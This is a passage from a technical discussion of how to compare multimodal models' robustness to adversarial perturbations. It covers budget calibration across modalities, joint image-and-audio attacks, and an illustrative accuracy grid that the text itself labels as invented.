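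The method is circular for ranking modalities, because it makes them all equally weak in the reference model. Using a different model does not fully solve the problem, because the ranking still depends on the reference. In the earlier linear example, defence A fails at a change of 0.5 to vision or 0.2 to audio, and defence B fails at 0.25 to vision or 0.33 to audio. With A as the reference, the limits are 0.5 for vision and 0.2 for audio, and vision looks like B's weak point. With B as the reference, B's two modalities look equally weak, and audio looks like A's weak point.

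The comparison still shows that B is weaker than A on vision and stronger on audio. This ranking holds in any units, but it compares the models within each modality, not the modalities with each other.

Researchers could instead choose budgets at which random noise has the same effect in each modality, then attack with those budgets. This avoids the circularity, because a model can withstand noise and still fail under attack. But for a linear model, the outcome depends only on the number of inputs, d, and not on what the model has learned. If the score's gradient has an l2 norm of g, an attack of l2 size ε can lower the score by εg. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about εg/√d, so the attack is about √d times as strong.

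With noise matched in this way, an image with 150,528 values looks about three times as vulnerable as one second of audio with 16,000 samples. Recording the audio at 48,000 samples per second reduces the ratio to about 1.8. Neural networks are not linear, so their results could differ from these ratios, and only that difference would be evidence about the model.

### Using the same method for joint attacks

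Calibrating budgets by effect is much more useful for testing whether changes to two modalities reinforce each other. If the image attack alone lowers performance by 60 points and the audio attack alone lowers it by 1, a joint attack will have much the same effect as the image attack. Setting the budgets so that each attack alone lowers performance by 10 points gives both modalities a fair chance to contribute.

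Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clips correctly. Ten of those fail under an image attack and ten under an audio attack. Four clips are in both groups, so 64 survive both attacks when they are run separately. If a joint attack leaves only 45 correct, 19 clips fail only when both inputs change. Testing each input separately misses these failures, so a model that passes both tests can still be unsafe.

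The results of Waseda and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation, although their budgets are not calibrated. For TeCoA-ITR, the image attack lowered the score by 5.4 points and the text attack by 18.4. Even if the two attacks never affected the same photograph, 59.3% would withstand both. Co-Attack, a joint method, left 52.9%, at least 6 points lower. SGA, the attack in the main table, left 27.5%, but it also coordinates changes across several pictures and captions, so combining modalities does not explain the whole gap.

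Another test splits the budget between two types of perturbation, each with its own calibrated limit. Using all of either limit lowers the reference model's accuracy by ten points, so if a mixture lowers it further, the extra loss must come from mixing. The same test can compare defences if the researcher keeps the limits fixed. Recalibrating for each defence would allow larger attacks on the more robust ones and hide their improvement.

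### A grid of budgets

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting accuracy against a range of budgets, so that the result does not depend on one threshold. Risse and colleagues likewise argue that scores at single budgets miss properties needed to compare classifiers fairly. With two modalities, the curve becomes a surface, and testing a grid of budget pairs is a practical way to sample it.

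Suppose one defence trains a video classifier on altered images and another trains it on altered sound. The table shows invented accuracies in per cent, with image training first in each cell and audio training second.

| Image budget | No audio change | Audio budget 0.002 | Audio budget 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image change | 84 / 88 | 70 / 82 | 50 / 74 |
| 2/255 | 80 / 72 | 64 / 63 | 42 / 55 |
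| 4/255 | 74 / 48 | 57 / 40 | 34 / 33 |

Image training is 26 points better when the attacker makes the largest image change and leaves the sound alone, and audio training is 24 points better in the opposite case. Along the middle row, image training leads at first, but audio training overtakes it as the audio budget grows. A paper that reported only the middle cell would show 64% against 63% and might call the defences equivalent. As with the linear defences whose results crossed, we need to know which attacks to expect before we can choose the better defence.

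The first row and column show single-source attacks, which also reveal each model's weaker modality. With image training, the model loses 14 points under the smallest audio change and only 10 under the largest image change, so audio is weaker for every pair of budgets in the grid. With audio training, it loses 16 points under the smallest image change and 14 under the largest audio change, so images are weaker for every pair.

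The grid also shows how much a calibrated exchange rate depends on the reference model. If effects grow steadily between the tested budgets, matching the harm from one unit of audio change takes more than 7.8 units of image change in the image-trained model, but less than 2 in the audio-trained model.

Averages over the grid also depend on which budgets were tested. Both defences average 61.7% over the full grid. Without the bottom row, audio training leads by 72.3% to 65.0%, and without the last column, image training leads by 71.5% to 65.5%. An average weights every tested pair of budgets equally, so adding one more large image budget would favour image training.

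Waseda and colleagues effectively report a grid with two image budgets and two text budgets, counting zero as a budget. Wang and colleagues tested a range of budgets for each sensor, but only with the other sensor unaltered. A full grid of budget combinations takes more computation. With three budgets per modality, including zero, two modalities give nine cells and three give 27. Every cell except the one without an attack requires a separate attack on the whole test set.

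The extra cells also help catch failed attacks, because no cell should have a higher score than a cell above it or to its left. If one does, the tester can report the lower score.
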